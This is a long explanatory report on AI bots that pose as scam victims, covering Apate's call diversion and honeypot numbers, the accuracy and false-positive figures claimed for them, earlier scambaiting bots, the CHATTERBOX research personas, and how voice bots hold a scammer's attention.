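# How AI Bots Waste Scammers' Time, and What It Achieves

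## What was reported, and how scam calls and scambaiting work

Scambaiting means posing as a potential victim to waste a scammer's time or learn how the scam works. Hobbyists have done it for more than twenty years, at first mostly by email. In this report, a bot is software that scambaits in calls or text conversations, and a scam bot is software that talks to victims for a scammer. Most recent bots generate their replies with a large language model, an AI system trained on text. They reply as a persona, an invented person with an age, accent, language, history and manner.

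In October 2026 the Australian company Apate told the news site TechCrunch that its bots had held 2.5 million conversations with suspected scammers and taken up 17 years of their time. That comes to about three and a half minutes a conversation. Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, a Gulf News retelling of the story, adds that the Australian telephone company TPG has diverted nearly 590,000 suspicious calls to the bots. If each diverted call counts as one conversation, TPG supplied a little under a quarter of the total, and the rest came from elsewhere. The bots also answer messages and emails, follow phishing links (links to fake websites that collect passwords or card details) and join the online groups where scammers advertise.

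All of these numbers come from Apate or its partners, and no independent party has fully audited them, according to 紫牛新闻's *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report. That same week, Apate was competing in Startup Battlefield 200, a contest for young companies at TechCrunch's own conference, where it was due to pitch to venture capitalists. It therefore had good reason to choose its most impressive totals, though that doesn't make them wrong.

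The TPG count is easier to check than the other two because earlier versions of it exist. GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators' trade body, gave more than 280,000 diverted calls by August 2025. The Australian's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave over 435,000 that December for Vodafone, a TPG brand in Australia. The three counts are consistent with one another, but growth appears to have slowed, from about 155,000 calls in roughly four months to about 155,000 in the next ten. The slowdown may be smaller than it looks, because these are publication dates and the August figure may already have been old when it appeared.

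The number of bots is much less clear. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank, 2025) described "thousands of AI-powered bot profiles" when it announced its partnership with Apate, and sixteen months later 紫牛新闻 reported more than 350,000 agents. Personas are very easy to copy, so neither number is a good measure of how many calls the system can take at once.

### Who pays for it

Apate sells to banks, telephone companies, government agencies and utilities, according to *Апате відправляє агентів ШІ під прикриттям, щоб їх шахраї могли обдурити* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site. Its best-known customers are TPG and Commonwealth Bank. Mobileum, which sells analytics software to telephone companies, plans to offer the service to operators in other countries. Members of the public can't buy the service, and there is no app.

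The customers are paying mainly for scam intelligence, meaning details that help to block a scam, such as the scammer's bank accounts, crypto wallets, telephone numbers and website addresses. A bank usually learns these only after a customer has lost money, when it is often too late to get the money back. If a bot gets the account number from the scammer first, the bank has a chance to stop the payment. Brad Joffe, Apate's cofounder and chief commercial officer, sells the service by arguing that a telephone company achieves little by blocking a number, because the scammer switches to another, and that a bank watching transactions steps in only after the scammer has reached the customer.

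*假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”！把“反诈”做成一门生意，这家“奇葩”公司把骗子整不会了*, an article by 张 for a Chinese financial news site, links demand for these bots to regulation. Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to reimburse victims of many scams in which the victim authorised the transfer. In Australia, most of the duties in a new anti-scam framework for banks, telephone companies and digital platforms apply from 31 March 2027. Commonwealth Bank spent more than A$900 million fighting fraud, scams, financial crime and cyber threats in its 2025 financial year, so a contract with a start-up is probably a small purchase by comparison.

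Two other results are reported alongside the October totals. EconoTimes' *Apate Completes $8.15 Million Seed Round for Scam-Engagement AI* (2026) reports that an unnamed Australian bank used Apate's information to break up 22 scam operations. Commonwealth Bank's customers lost 76% less to scams than at the peak, but 张 notes that the bank introduced several other protections over the same period, so the fall can't be credited to Apate alone.

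### From a family picnic to a company

Apate's founder and chief executive is Dali Kaafar, a professor of cyber security at Macquarie University in Sydney. By his account, the idea dates from November 2021, when a scammer claiming to be from a well-known technology company rang during a family picnic. Kaafar played along to amuse his children and kept the man talking for 44 minutes. In an earlier version of the story, Molloy (2023) reports in *Scamming the scammers* that the call lasted 40 minutes and interrupted lunch. In both versions, Kaafar concluded that the scammer could not reach anyone else during the call, but that he had lost just as much time himself, a problem that software would remove.

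An Australian national intelligence grant programme partly funded the university project that followed. Kaafar's team first extracted the patterns of scammers' scripts from recordings of more than 100 scam calls, according to Thomson Reuters. The researchers then trained chatbots on real scam conversations and gave them cloned voices. To attract live calls, they used honeypot numbers, which belong to no real customer. Kaafar called these "dirty" numbers, and the team spread them on web pages and in spam apps until scammers found them. By June 2023, calls with the bots averaged five minutes. The target was 40 minutes, about the length of Kaafar's own call with a scammer.

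Molloy says the bots' primary objective at that stage was to keep scammers on the line, with intelligence as a useful extra. Kaafar hoped that scam calling would become unprofitable if telephone companies sent the bots the calls they were already blocking. By 2026, the main task was to get information such as account details from scammers, according to 紫牛新闻, and customers could have the bots pursue a particular bank account or wallet. The change makes commercial sense because a bank can act on an account number but can do very little with a scammer's wasted time. It also means that Apate now makes two separate claims, one about wasting time and one about gathering information, and either could be true without the other.

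The spin-out company was founded in 2024 according to most accounts, and in 2023 according to others. Kaafar's cofounders are Joffe and Peter Eckermann. A pilot with Commonwealth Bank began in August 2024, and the bank announced the full partnership in June 2025. James Roberts, who runs the bank's fraud group, supported it with the older argument that bots take up time scammers would otherwise spend on Australians.

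The TPG pilot produced the first detailed public results. Besides the 280,000 calls, GSMA reported that the pilot wasted more than 100 days of scammers' time and prevented over $7.6 million in losses. The loss figure is an estimate based on a method from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, a government body, not a count of money that stayed in customers' accounts. The longest conversation lasted 54 minutes, longer than Kaafar's own call, according to GSMA's *Apate.ai*, a shorter page on the same pilot.

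Apate.AI has raised money twice and called it a seed round both times. Startup Daily's *AI-powered cyber-intelligence startup Apate.AI nabs $2.5 million Seed round* (2025) covered the first, which the Australian fund OIF Ventures led and Investible contributed to. The second raised $8.15 million in August 2026, and EconoTimes put total funding at nearly $10 million. These figures are consistent if the first round was in Australian dollars and the second in US dollars. Apate has since re-registered in Delaware and plans to open a London office.

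### How a phone scam makes money

Scammers make many calls, and very few succeed. Internet telephony lets them call cheaply from anywhere and display almost any number as the caller's. Australian telephone companies blocked well over half a billion scam calls between 2020 and mid-2023, but people there still received plenty. Most calls that get through earn nothing, because nobody answers or the person hangs up. Kaafar says scammers make a large profit from a small number of victims, with each scammer making thousands of calls a week.

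People who stay on the line hear a script. In one example from The Australian, the caller claims to be from Amazon's fraud department and says that someone has charged $999.98 to the customer's account for a MacBook Pro. The charge is invented to alarm the customer and give the caller a reason to offer help, which might involve installing a program that lets the caller control the computer, or moving savings to a "safe" account. This part is slow because the caller has to explain, reassure, answer objections and often guide a nervous person through unfamiliar screens, and so far it has mostly required a human. Some callers are ordinary paid staff, while others are forced to work in scam compounds, which are guarded sites where many people, some of them trafficked, run scams.

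Eventually the caller has to ask for money, which means revealing how they collect it. Scammers rarely have bank transfers sent to their own accounts. They usually use a mule account, which is a bank account, often in another person's name, for receiving and moving stolen money. They then quickly move the money to other accounts or into cryptocurrency. Other scripts end with a wallet address, a gift card or a fake login page. A bot that has played along convincingly can collect these details without paying anything. Researchers measure this with the disclosure rate, the share of conversations in which the scammer reveals payment details. The rate depends heavily on which conversations a study counts, because a call that ends after ten seconds never reaches a payment request.

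Australia's competition regulator estimates that Australians lost over A$3.1 billion to scams of all kinds in 2022. In 2024 they lost just over A$2 billion across about 494,000 reported incidents, or roughly A$4,000 per report. Many people who report scams lost no money, so the average loss among those who did must be much higher, and one successful scam can pay for many failed calls.

A few lost minutes matter to a scammer because, although dialling costs almost nothing, the slow, persuasive part of the call takes up a person, and an operation has only so many people. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 200 people answer a caller's calls. All but two hang up after a minute, the other two go through the whole script for an hour each, and one of them pays. The caller has worked 318 minutes for one payment. If ten more calls reach a bot and last ten minutes each, the caller works 418 minutes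 for the same payment. Earnings per hour drop by 24%, although bots took fewer than one call in twenty. With bot calls of three and a half minutes, Apate's overall average, the drop is about 10%.

The bot does this damage by resembling the one person in a hundred worth talking to. Someone who hangs up takes a minute of the scammer's time, while someone who seems confused but willing takes much more. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made a related argument in his 2012 paper *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?*, about the emails that promise a share of a fortune. He argued that sending the emails is nearly free but corresponding with the people who reply is expensive, so scammers profit from writing emails so implausible that only the most gullible answer. Scambaiters deliberately get past this filter by answering even though they recognize the scam.

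Wasting a caller's time hurts a scam operation only if that time is scarce. Paid callers cost wages, and coerced callers cost less but still occupy a desk and a phone line that could be used to scam someone else. If a bot makes the scam call, an extra ten minutes costs the operation very little, and most of the argument for wasting its time no longer applies.

### Scambaiting before Apate

The best-known early scambaiters gathered on websites such as 419 Eater, named after the section of the Nigerian criminal code that covers fraud. They answered advance-fee emails, in which the scammer asks for a small payment to release a large one, and then invented reasons to delay. Some went much further. Sizov recalls scammers who read whole books aloud for their supposed victims, and others who got ridiculous tattoos. Later scambaiters moved to telephone scams and filmed themselves for YouTube. Richard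 Buckland, a professor of cybercrime at the University of New South Wales, distinguishes Apate from this tradition, parts of which he regards as amateur or as vigilantism. Human scambaiters also have to spend an hour of their own time to waste an hour of a scammer's, a limit Kaafar ran into at his picnic.

Lenny is a set of recordings, in circulation since the early 2010s, in which a rambling old man says he can't hear very well, brings up his daughters and gets distracted by some ducks. A simple program plays the recordings, so nobody has to stay on the line. It doesn't process what the caller says. It waits until the caller stops speaking, plays the next clip, and goes back to an earlier one when it runs out. In 2017 Merve Sahin, Marc Relieu and Aurélien Francillon studied several hundred recorded Lenny calls that were publicly available online. The calls lasted about ten minutes on average,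 and in the 200 or so that they analysed closely, only about one caller in twenty said outright that they were talking to a recording. People tend to post the funny calls, so the true average is probably lower, and many of the callers were telemarketers rather than criminals. Even so, the calls show that a bot doesn't have to be elaborate to keep people talking, because a caller who badly wants a sale will put up with a lot from a confused old man.

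Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organisation, applied the idea to email in 2017 with a bot called Re:scam. People forwarded scam emails to the bot, which replied to the scammer from another address, under one of several personas, with a stream of questions and jokes. Netsafe reported that it sent more than a million emails and wasted over five years of scammers' time, a claim like Apate's 17 years. Phone calls can be timed, but an email exchange doesn't record how long the scammer spent reading and typing, so the five years must rest on an assumption about each message.

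The Jolly Roger Telephone Company turned the telephone version into a small business. Its founder, the American Roger Anderson, recorded a cast of distractible characters, and subscribers transferred unwanted calls to them. In 2023 he added GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, so that the characters could respond to what the caller said. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that several thousand customers were paying about $25 a year, and that the bots could keep a caller on the line for up to 15 minutes. The subscribers were mostly buying revenge and entertainment, and no one was trying to collect the scammers' account numbers.

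The British telephone company O2 introduced "Daisy" in November 2024, when Apate was already in its pilot with Commonwealth Bank. Daisy is an AI grandmother who talks at length about her family and her knitting. The system turns the scammer's speech into text, uses a language model to write a reply, and reads it out in an elderly voice. O2 worked with Jim Browning, a well-known YouTube scambaiter, and got Daisy's phone numbers onto the lists that scammers use to make calls. O2 said in its announcement that Daisy had kept some scammers on the line for up to 40 minutes, but it gave no average.

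These earlier bots reached scammers only when a member of the public handed over a call or an email, or when a scammer happened to dial a planted number. Apate also uses planted numbers, but its arrangement with TPG adds call diversion, in which the telephone company routes suspected scam calls to a bot instead of to the customer. This gives the bots more calls than any hobbyist could get. Lenny's users had usually heard the caller for themselves before handing over the call, but the telephone company has to decide whether a call is a scam before anyone answers it. Some of its decisions will be false positives, meaning genuine calls or messages wrongly treated as scams.

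## Routing scammers to a bot instead of a person

A telephone company can divert a scammer's call to a bot, or the scammer can dial a planted number. Online, the scammer can message a fictitious person, or the bot can make contact first. These routes differ mainly in how sure anyone can be that the other party is a scammer. It is hardest to be sure when a telephone company diverts a call, because the caller has dialled a real customer, who may want the call.

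### Call diversion

TPG was already filtering calls with CallShield, a system from the network software supplier Mavenir, when it began sending some calls to Apate. EFTM's *TPG Telecom launches AI powered CallShield to protect customers from scams* (2024) describes CallShield as a machine-learning system that checks how subscribers behave and adapts to changing network conditions. It blocked almost 19 million calls in the first half of 2024, up from 4.9 million a year earlier, according to TelecomTV's *Australia’s TPG Telecom taps Mavenir to boost voice security for mobile users*.

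The easiest signal to check is the caller's number. 1Stream's *TPG Telecom/ Vodafone RVA* explains that TPG blocks numbers used in confirmed scams and numbers on a "do not originate" list. Such a list holds numbers that organisations use only to receive calls, like a bank's enquiry line, so a call that seems to come from one of them must be displaying a false number.

Lists don't help much when a scammer displays a new number, so filters also look at calling patterns. If a number is suddenly used to call thousands of strangers, and most of them hang up within seconds, it probably doesn't belong to an ordinary caller. Some countries, including the United States, Canada, France and Brazil, have also introduced measures to verify callers. According to the trade site Enterprise Security Tech, these work well within a country if the phone companies at both ends support them, but are much less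 reliable across borders.

Some operators now look for synthetic voices too. According to RCR Wireless' *Can AI help stop “Wangiri” and voice spoofing?* (2026), they compare the sound of a call with known "fingerprints" of voice-generating software, and can do so before the phone rings. But a caller normally says nothing until somebody answers, so this check seems better suited to a call that a bot has already picked up.

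Once the filter flags a call, the telephone company can block it, divert it or warn the customer. In Britain, Vodafone (2026) shows an alert on the screen and lets the customer decide whether to answer. TPG mostly blocks the calls. The Australian reported that by mid-December 2025, TPG's Vodafone brand had blocked 37 million fraudulent calls that year and had diverted 435,000 since April, a little over 1% of the combined total.

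Vodafone would otherwise have blocked those 435,000 calls, so diverting them to a bot made the intended customers no safer. The case for diversion is that it takes up the scammer's time and may lead them to reveal information. Vodafone also wanted to fill a gap in what it knew about scam calls. Customers often forward scam texts to its fraud department, but after a call they may remember only part of what the scammer said, or feel too embarrassed to repeat it.

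Since March 2025, TPG has played blocked callers a recording that begins "This call did not reach your intended destination" and gives a code that an honest caller can use to complain to their own telephone company. A scammer who hears it learns straight away that the number no longer works and switches to another. If TPG diverts the call instead, it connects and a bot with an ordinary voice answers, so the scammer has less reason to abandon the number and TPG can go on recognising it.

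The bot also answers innocent callers whose calls are wrongly diverted. TPG's system has what GSMA calls a "false positive escape", which restores these calls in under 20 seconds. GSMA doesn't explain how it works, but presumably the bot answers, the caller says who they are and what they want, software judges that the call is probably genuine, and the network connects it to the customer. The software may have only a sentence or two to go on. A courier looking for the right front door should be easy to recognise, but a bank's real fraud team would be harder because scammers copy its opening lines.

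The 20-second figure applies to calls that the system recognises as genuine, and GSMA doesn't report how many genuine calls the system recognises or misses. Some callers will hang up when a stranger answers, before they can be transferred. The transfer could also let a scammer reach the customer if their opening sounds ordinary enough.

It is unclear how many calls go to the bots each day. In June 2025, the Australian Department of Education's *Groundbreaking research tackling real-world problem* (2025) reported Kaafar as saying that one telephone company was using the technology on almost 10,000 scam calls a day. If that company was TPG, it would have diverted 435,000 calls in about six weeks at that rate, but it took from April to December, at fewer than 2,000 a day. Startup Daily wrote that the bots could answer "up to" 10,000 scam calls daily, so the higher figure is probably their capacity.

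### How many diverted calls are genuine?

Even a very accurate filter can send many innocent people to a bot, because genuine calls far outnumber scams. If 2% of 1,000,000 calls are scams and the detector classifies 98% of each kind correctly, it flags 19,600 of the 20,000 scam calls. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 980,000 genuine calls, another 19,600, so half of the calls sent to the bot are genuine.

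The 2% is only an assumption, and the answer changes a lot with it. When Telecom Egypt first switched on a voice firewall, the system identified more than 8% of all calls as fraudulent, according to The Fast Mode. Scammers then largely gave up on the network, and calls with faked numbers fell by roughly 90%. The 8% includes whatever mistakes the firewall made, but it gives an idea of the range. Here is the same imaginary detector at three levels of scam traffic:

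| Scams per 1,000,000 calls | Scam calls flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Innocent share of flagged calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (8%) | 78,400 | 18,400 | 19% |
| 20,000 (2%) | 19,600 | 19,600 | 50% |
| 8,000 (0.8%) | 7,840 | 19,840 | 72% |

When a filter scares away nine-tenths of scam calls, it still flags about as many genuine calls as before. A larger share of the calls it flags will therefore be genuine, unless the operator requires stronger evidence before flagging a call.

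GSMA reports "98% scam traffic detection accuracy" for TPG but does not define the figure. If it is the share of all calls that the filter judged correctly, it is nearly useless, because when 2% of calls are scams, a filter that never flags anything also scores 98%. If it is the share of scam calls that the filter caught, it doesn't measure how many genuine calls were diverted. It could also be the share of diverted calls that were scams. In that case, about 5,600 of the pilot's 280,000 diverted calls were genuine, whereas the worked example would imply 140,000.

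There is some reason to prefer the lower number. Apate can check the conversation from every diverted call, but nobody listens to the calls that the filter lets through, so the share of diverted calls that were scams is by far the easiest of these figures to measure. TPG also diverts such a small part of what it blocks that it could be choosing only the clearest cases. This is guesswork, though, and the real share will stay unknown until TPG or Apate says what the 98% measures.

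TPG isn't unusual in this. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* criticizes a detector's promoters for saying it identified 90% of scams without giving a figure for how often it mistook legitimate calls for scams.

The errors won't affect all callers equally either. Enterprise Security Tech lists banks, hospitals, insurers, retailers and international contact centres among the businesses most exposed, because their calls cross borders and arrive with numbers that the receiving network can't easily verify. People whose numbers are displayed by scammers are also at risk. 1Stream warns that if TPG blocks a number after a confirmed scam, the genuine owner's calls may be affected too. If calls from that number were diverted instead, the owner might reach a bot.

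### Offering diversion to other operators

In September 2026, Apate and Mobileum announced a partnership to bring call diversion to other telephone companies. Mobileum's analytics platform has more than 1,000 customers, according to Mobileum's *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026). The combined system detects suspicious calls and diverts them to Apate's bots. Any bank accounts, payment details or web addresses that the scammers reveal go into Mobileum's fraud-prevention products.

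An operator that already uses Mobileum would presumably have less to build, although GSMA rated the cost low even for TPG, which needed only minor changes to its network. The larger potential benefit is that Mobileum could take an account number a scammer gives a bot on one network and use it to protect customers on another. The announcement names no operator that has adopted the service, and Telecompaper's *Mobileum and Apate.ai partner on conversational AI agents* describes a collaboration that has yet to start. TPG's accuracy figure wouldn't apply to a new network, because the share of scam calls will be different there.

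### Honeypot numbers

Honeypot numbers avoid most of the false-positive problem, because no customer is waiting for the call. Kaafar told CommBank that Apate runs a "vast and constantly growing network" of them with its partner telephone companies. The companies connect the numbers to their networks, and Apate makes sure scammers can find them, as the university team did with its "dirty" numbers. Anyone who calls or texts one of these numbers reaches a bot, so nobody has to judge the call beforehand.

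Some callers will still be innocent. People misdial, and a number may keep getting calls meant for its previous owner. Telemarketers also use harvested numbers, and they aren't necessarily criminals. Even so, a far higher proportion of calls should be scams than on an ordinary line.

Honeypot numbers attract only some kinds of scammer. They can reach callers who collect numbers from the web, buy lists or dial at random, but a scammer working from stolen customer records has no reason to ring a number that belongs to no customer. Amelia Limbrick, who manages fraud and scam governance at Vodafone, told The Australian about a caller who claimed to be from her bank and knew the last four digits of her credit card. She believed the caller for about 11 minutes. Call diversion could catch a call like that if the filter flagged it, but a honeypot number would probably never receive it.

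On either route, the caller may be a recorded message or a scam bot. In Marketplace's *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers* (2025), Kaafar said these are a minority of the callers Apate's bots talk to. Apate still keeps some of these conversations going to learn what kind of scam is behind them and what personal information the scammers want.

### Answering messages and seeking out scams

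By January 2025 Apate had added a text product, beginning with WhatsApp, and by June its bots could handle up to 2,500 scam texts a day. In the simplest case, the bot replies to a scam message as an interested victim. Scammers often try to start a conversation by mentioning a job or an investment, or by pretending to have texted the wrong person. A honeypot number can receive these messages directly. A bot can also write to the sender of a message that somebody else received, although many scammers never answer an opening message.

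Other messages contain a phishing link, which the bot can follow. A bank or telephone company can use the web address to have the site blocked, and the page shows which organisation the scammers are imitating and what information they want. Getting this information doesn't require a conversation, but following the link may not waste any of a scammer's time, because the fake page collects details automatically.

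紫牛新闻 reports that Apate's bots also search forums and online groups for signs of scams, then approach suspected scammers while posing as potential victims. The same article says the unnamed Australian bank that disrupted 22 scam operations did so with outbound bots, which make the first contact. Outbound bots reach scams that would never appear on a telephone network, such as investment groups that recruit through social media.

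The evidence that someone is a scammer is weaker in an online group than on a honeypot phone line. Someone who rings a honeypot number has at least made an unsolicited call, but someone who praises an investment in a group may be a victim who still believes in it and wants friends to join. The bot, or whoever set its rules, has to distinguish scammers from victims before it starts deceiving anyone.

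### Personas placed online

A bot can also wait on social media for a scammer to write to it. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CHATTERBOX. The team built it at the University of California San Diego to study pig butchering, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. These scammers often find their victims on social media, so a honeypot telephone number would miss many of them.

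The researchers invented 37 American personas, ranging in age from their thirties to their seventies. The language model's instructions gave each one a common name, a home in a large city, a job, a family, finances and hobbies. To make selfies, the team replaced the face in a real photograph with a generated one, then generated the same face in other poses. The personas had accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky, two social networks where the team had met many scammers in earlier trials. Each persona also had its own residential internet connection, because the networks might otherwise have noticed the pattern and banned the accounts.

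An empty profile attracts little attention, so software kept the accounts mildly active. It checked them at irregular intervals, except when it was night for the persona. On a small share of checks, about 15% in the paper's example, it liked or reposted something popular, followed a suggested account or, on Truth Social, joined a group. It followed back anyone who followed a persona so that that person could send a private message, but it never wrote to anyone first.

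A human reviewer checked each incoming message before it reached the language model. The reviewer looked at the text, the sender's username and photograph, and the persona contacted, then either ignored the message or picked a stock greeting such as "Hi, nice to meet you". The software sent these greetings after random delays, because a scammer who had written to several personas might notice if they all answered at once.

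The language model wrote the replies from then on, but a person had to approve the first ten exchanges with each sender. After that, reviewers could let the model answer by itself, with a check after every ten further messages from the scammer. The team ended any conversation that didn't clearly look like a scam, and the bot stopped writing if the other person did. Apate's outbound bots, by contrast, approach people who haven't contacted them.

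Scammers often wanted to move to an encrypted messaging app, where the social network couldn't see the conversation. The bot first asked which apps they used, which could reveal more usernames and phone numbers. It then made excuses about every app except WhatsApp, the only one the system supported, and asked for the scammer's number without giving its own. Once a reviewer had approved the move, the bot introduced itself again on WhatsApp. The team had only eight WhatsApp accounts, so personas with the same first name shared one. If a scammer was already talking to one persona on WhatsApp and invited another with the same first name to move there, the system stopped the second conversation.

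In one trial conversation, a self-described Ukrainian beautician wrote to "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer, to say his posts were interesting. After five days, she asked to move to another app. A week later, after much talk about meals, exercise and bitcoin, she was pressing him to install a trading app on his iPhone. The researchers ended the conversation on day 28 without installing the trading app, and she wrote that she was very worried about him.

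Over seven weeks in July and August 2025, 4,725 accounts contacted the personas, and the team conversed with 568 of them, or 12%. Reviewers chose which accounts to answer, so the 12% isn't a success rate. Spokoyny and colleagues call all 4,725 scammer accounts, but most can be judged only by a profile and an opening message. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over nearly eight days, and the longest reached 487 messages over 46 days.

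The paper puts the share of conversations in which scammers asked to change platform at about a third in one passage and 63.4% in another. The lower figure is probably the share that moved, since 254 of the 765 conversations (33%) went to WhatsApp. That would mean about half of the scammers who asked went through with it. Conversations that moved had a median length of 55 messages if they began on Bluesky and 73 if they began on Truth Social, compared with about 20 for those that stayed. The move may not have caused much of this difference, since a scammer who already thinks a victim is promising has more reason to suggest moving.

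Scammers rarely revealed payment details, and usually did so late in the conversation. They gave a crypto address in 2.9% of all the conversations analysed and an account on the payment service Cash App in 3.7%, typically after 70 or more messages. Both figures were 7.7% among conversations that moved to WhatsApp. Overall, 16.9% of conversations produced something investigators could use, including payment details, links, email addresses, phone numbers and revealing images.

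The scammers also checked who they were talking to. They asked for a selfie in a fifth of conversations, and many asked outright whether they were talking to a real person. Some used "alaye", a word Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time on a colleague. The bot replied that it didn't know the word, as a real victim probably would have.

The language model cost about $2 a day at its busiest. That figure excludes the cost of the reviewers, who had to look at every new contact and approve the first ten exchanges with anyone they answered.

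## Keeping the scammer in conversation

Once a scammer reaches a bot, the bot has to hold their attention. A voice bot is much harder to build than a text bot because it has to reply within about a second, while a text bot can take minutes or hours without seeming odd.

### One turn of a phone call

Suppose a scammer rings, claiming to be a technician from the broadband company who has noticed errors on the line. He wants the customer to install a program that will give him access to the computer, supposedly to fix them. A bot answers him in the same three steps as O2's Daisy, using a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. The language model receives the conversation so far, including his latest words, and a description of the persona. It might generate the reply, "Is that the box with the green lights?"

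The bot also has to detect when the scammer has finished speaking. Lenny waited for a silence. The wait has to be long enough that the bot doesn't talk over callers who pause for breath, but a longer wait delays every reply. Newer systems can also consider what the caller is saying, because someone who says "now I need you to click on" hasn't finished.

Each step lengthens the silence the caller hears. In a made-up but realistic example, the bot might need 400 milliseconds to decide that the caller has stopped, 100 to complete the transcript, 400 to get the first words from the language model, 150 to produce the first sound and 150 to send it over the telephone network. The total is 1.2 seconds. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, so a gap of over a second, repeated throughout a call, sounds like a bad line or a machine.

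Kaafar told Marketplace that his bots work to a limit of about 300 milliseconds. He called this a big challenge that Apate had solved, but didn't say where the timing starts and stops. No system could run all the steps in my made-up example one after another in that time, so a fast one has to overlap them. It transcribes while the caller is still talking, starts composing a reply before he finishes, and starts speaking the reply before the language model has finished writing it. Apate builds its voice bots with Amazon's cloud services, using Bedrock for language models and SageMaker for speech models. The connection to SageMaker carries data both ways at once, which allows this kind of overlap.

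A bot can also hide some of the delay by immediately playing an "um" or a "hang on a minute" while the language model generates the rest of the reply. The persona helps too, because callers expect an elderly or distracted person to be slow.

If the caller interrupts, the bot should stop talking almost at once, as a person would, but it shouldn't stop every time he coughs or says "okay". It also has to track how much of its reply he heard. Otherwise the language model may later refer to something it wrote but the bot never said aloud.

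Noise from a busy call centre causes speech recognition errors, so the bot may answer a question the scammer didn't ask. This is occasionally plausible if the bot's persona is confused. The bot's own audio also needs background noise, because a voice with complete silence behind it sounds like a studio recording. If the persona claims to be driving, the scammer should hear traffic.

### What is known about Apate's bots

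Apate has published little about how its bots work. Kaafar calls the persona a "perfect victim". According to Сизов, the bots pose as people of different ages, genders and accents, and speak several languages. *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*, a case study by Australia's Economic Accelerator, the government programme that gave the project a grant, includes a video of a bot with an Australian accent. Startup Daily's *A smack in the bots* (2025) reported that others use colloquial Australian phrases and swear. Nobody could write personas for 350,000 bots by hand, so software presumably combines the ages, accents and life stories.

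The university team trained its early chatbots on scam emails and chat logs as well as recorded calls, according to Molloy. In Thomson Reuters' *Conversational AI trained to bust scammers’ business models using scam script patterns*, Kaafar contrasted Apate with Siri and Alexa, whose designers try to keep interactions short. Apate's objective function, the score a system is designed to increase, favoured long interactions. Kaafar didn't explain whether the team trained the language model directly on that score or kept the designs that produced longer calls.

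Conversation length alone is a poor objective for a bot that also has to find out where the money goes. A bot rewarded only for length might learn to avoid the subject of payment, since a scammer who doesn't get paid when it comes up has little reason to stay. Kaafar told Marketplace that the bots can also pursue a particular objective, and that they "compete against each other" to get new information each time, but gave no details.

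In the same interview, from January 2025, he said that conversations very often lasted 20 to 27 minutes, with some reaching 50 minutes and a few going on for hours. The October 2026 totals average three and a half minutes per conversation. Both can be true if a minority of calls run long and many more end almost immediately. Staff count how often scammers swear at the bots, a sign that the scammer stayed long enough to care, and they celebrated the first time it happened.

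### The stages of a scam

A fluent reply doesn't help much if it comes at the wrong point in the scam. In *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023), Wood, Kepkowski, Kaafar and colleagues at Macquarie wanted to give bots a way to follow what the scammer was doing. Victims rarely record their calls, so the researchers used YouTube videos in which scambaiters played the victim. Of the 825 videos they collected, 341 contained usable conversation, and the transcripts cover 90 hours, or about 16 minutes each on average. They cut everything after the scambaiter revealed the trick, because by then the scammer was no longer following a script.

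The researchers looked for the stages in two steps. First, they ran a topic model, which groups pieces of text that use similar language, over everything the scammers said. It produced 50 groups, which they labeled after reading examples from each. One was about gift cards. Another was about an abandoned car in Texas containing blood and drugs, part of a story scammers tell to convince people that criminals have used their social security number. The researchers could then write each call as a sequence of topics.

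The second step used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assumes a sequence comes from a small number of hidden states. Each state tends to produce certain topics and has a certain chance of leading to each of the others. For each kind of scam, the researchers found the states and chances that best explained the calls, without defining the states in advance. This gave 11 states for social security scams, nine for fake refunds, seven for technical support and five for fake rewards.

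In the first three kinds, the states followed the same broad order: a greeting, an explanation of the problem, instructions, and an attempt to get money. The order was less clear in the reward scams, probably because the team had only 25 of them. To check the model, three researchers labelled one call of each kind by hand. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement with the model was between 0.52 and 0.61 for the first three kinds and 0.28 for rewards. This is a very small check, but it suggests that people could also recognise the patterns the model found.

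Wood and colleagues then tested whether software could follow a call as it happened. It could usually identify which of the four scams was being attempted from the scammer's first utterance alone, with scores of 85% to 95%, and these rose to 92% to 98% after five or six utterances. It was worse at identifying the exact stage of the scam, which it got right 47% to 59% of the time, or 70% to 91% if the stage just before or after also counted. The tests assumed that every call was a scam, so they don't show whether the software could recognise a genuine caller.

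A bot that follows the stages of a scam can fit its replies to each one. While the broadband technician is explaining the errors, it can listen and sound worried. Once he starts giving instructions, it can have trouble finding the right button, and it can save other excuses for the request for money. Wood and colleagues thought bots needed this help because the language models of the time wrote fluently but often lost track of the situation. Current models can probably identify the stage from the conversation, but a separate tracker would still be useful for comparing thousands of calls and detecting changes in a script.

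The transcripts also contain hints about how a bot should behave at each stage. Scammers were angriest while explaining the problem and often ordered the victim not to interrupt. One threatened to suspend a social security number over an interruption. A bot loses nothing by letting them talk. Small talk tended to occur near the request for payment. Wood and colleagues suspect this was partly the scammer trying to relax the victim and partly the scambaiter changing the subject.

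All of this evidence comes from calls that scambaiters performed for an audience. They exaggerated, led calls further off course as they went on, and published the ones that worked. The scams were almost all American. The scammers' scripts are probably real enough, since the scammers believed they had a victim, but the transcripts are a weaker guide to how long an ordinary call would last.

### Advice from human scambaiters

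Videos show the call but not the preparation. For *Beyond the Prank*, Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who bait technical-support scammers, such as the broadband technician. The researchers offered $30 an interview, received 146 applications, and screened out people who seemed to be after the money. To check the screening, they interviewed two of the people they had rejected, and both turned out to be frauds.

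About half of the scambaiters prepare a persona before they call. One keeps a cheat sheet for each persona, with an invented birthday, address, social security number and set of card numbers. Another said the hard part is remembering all the details when using several personas. Software can keep track of them easily, because it can include the sheet in the language model's instructions at every turn.

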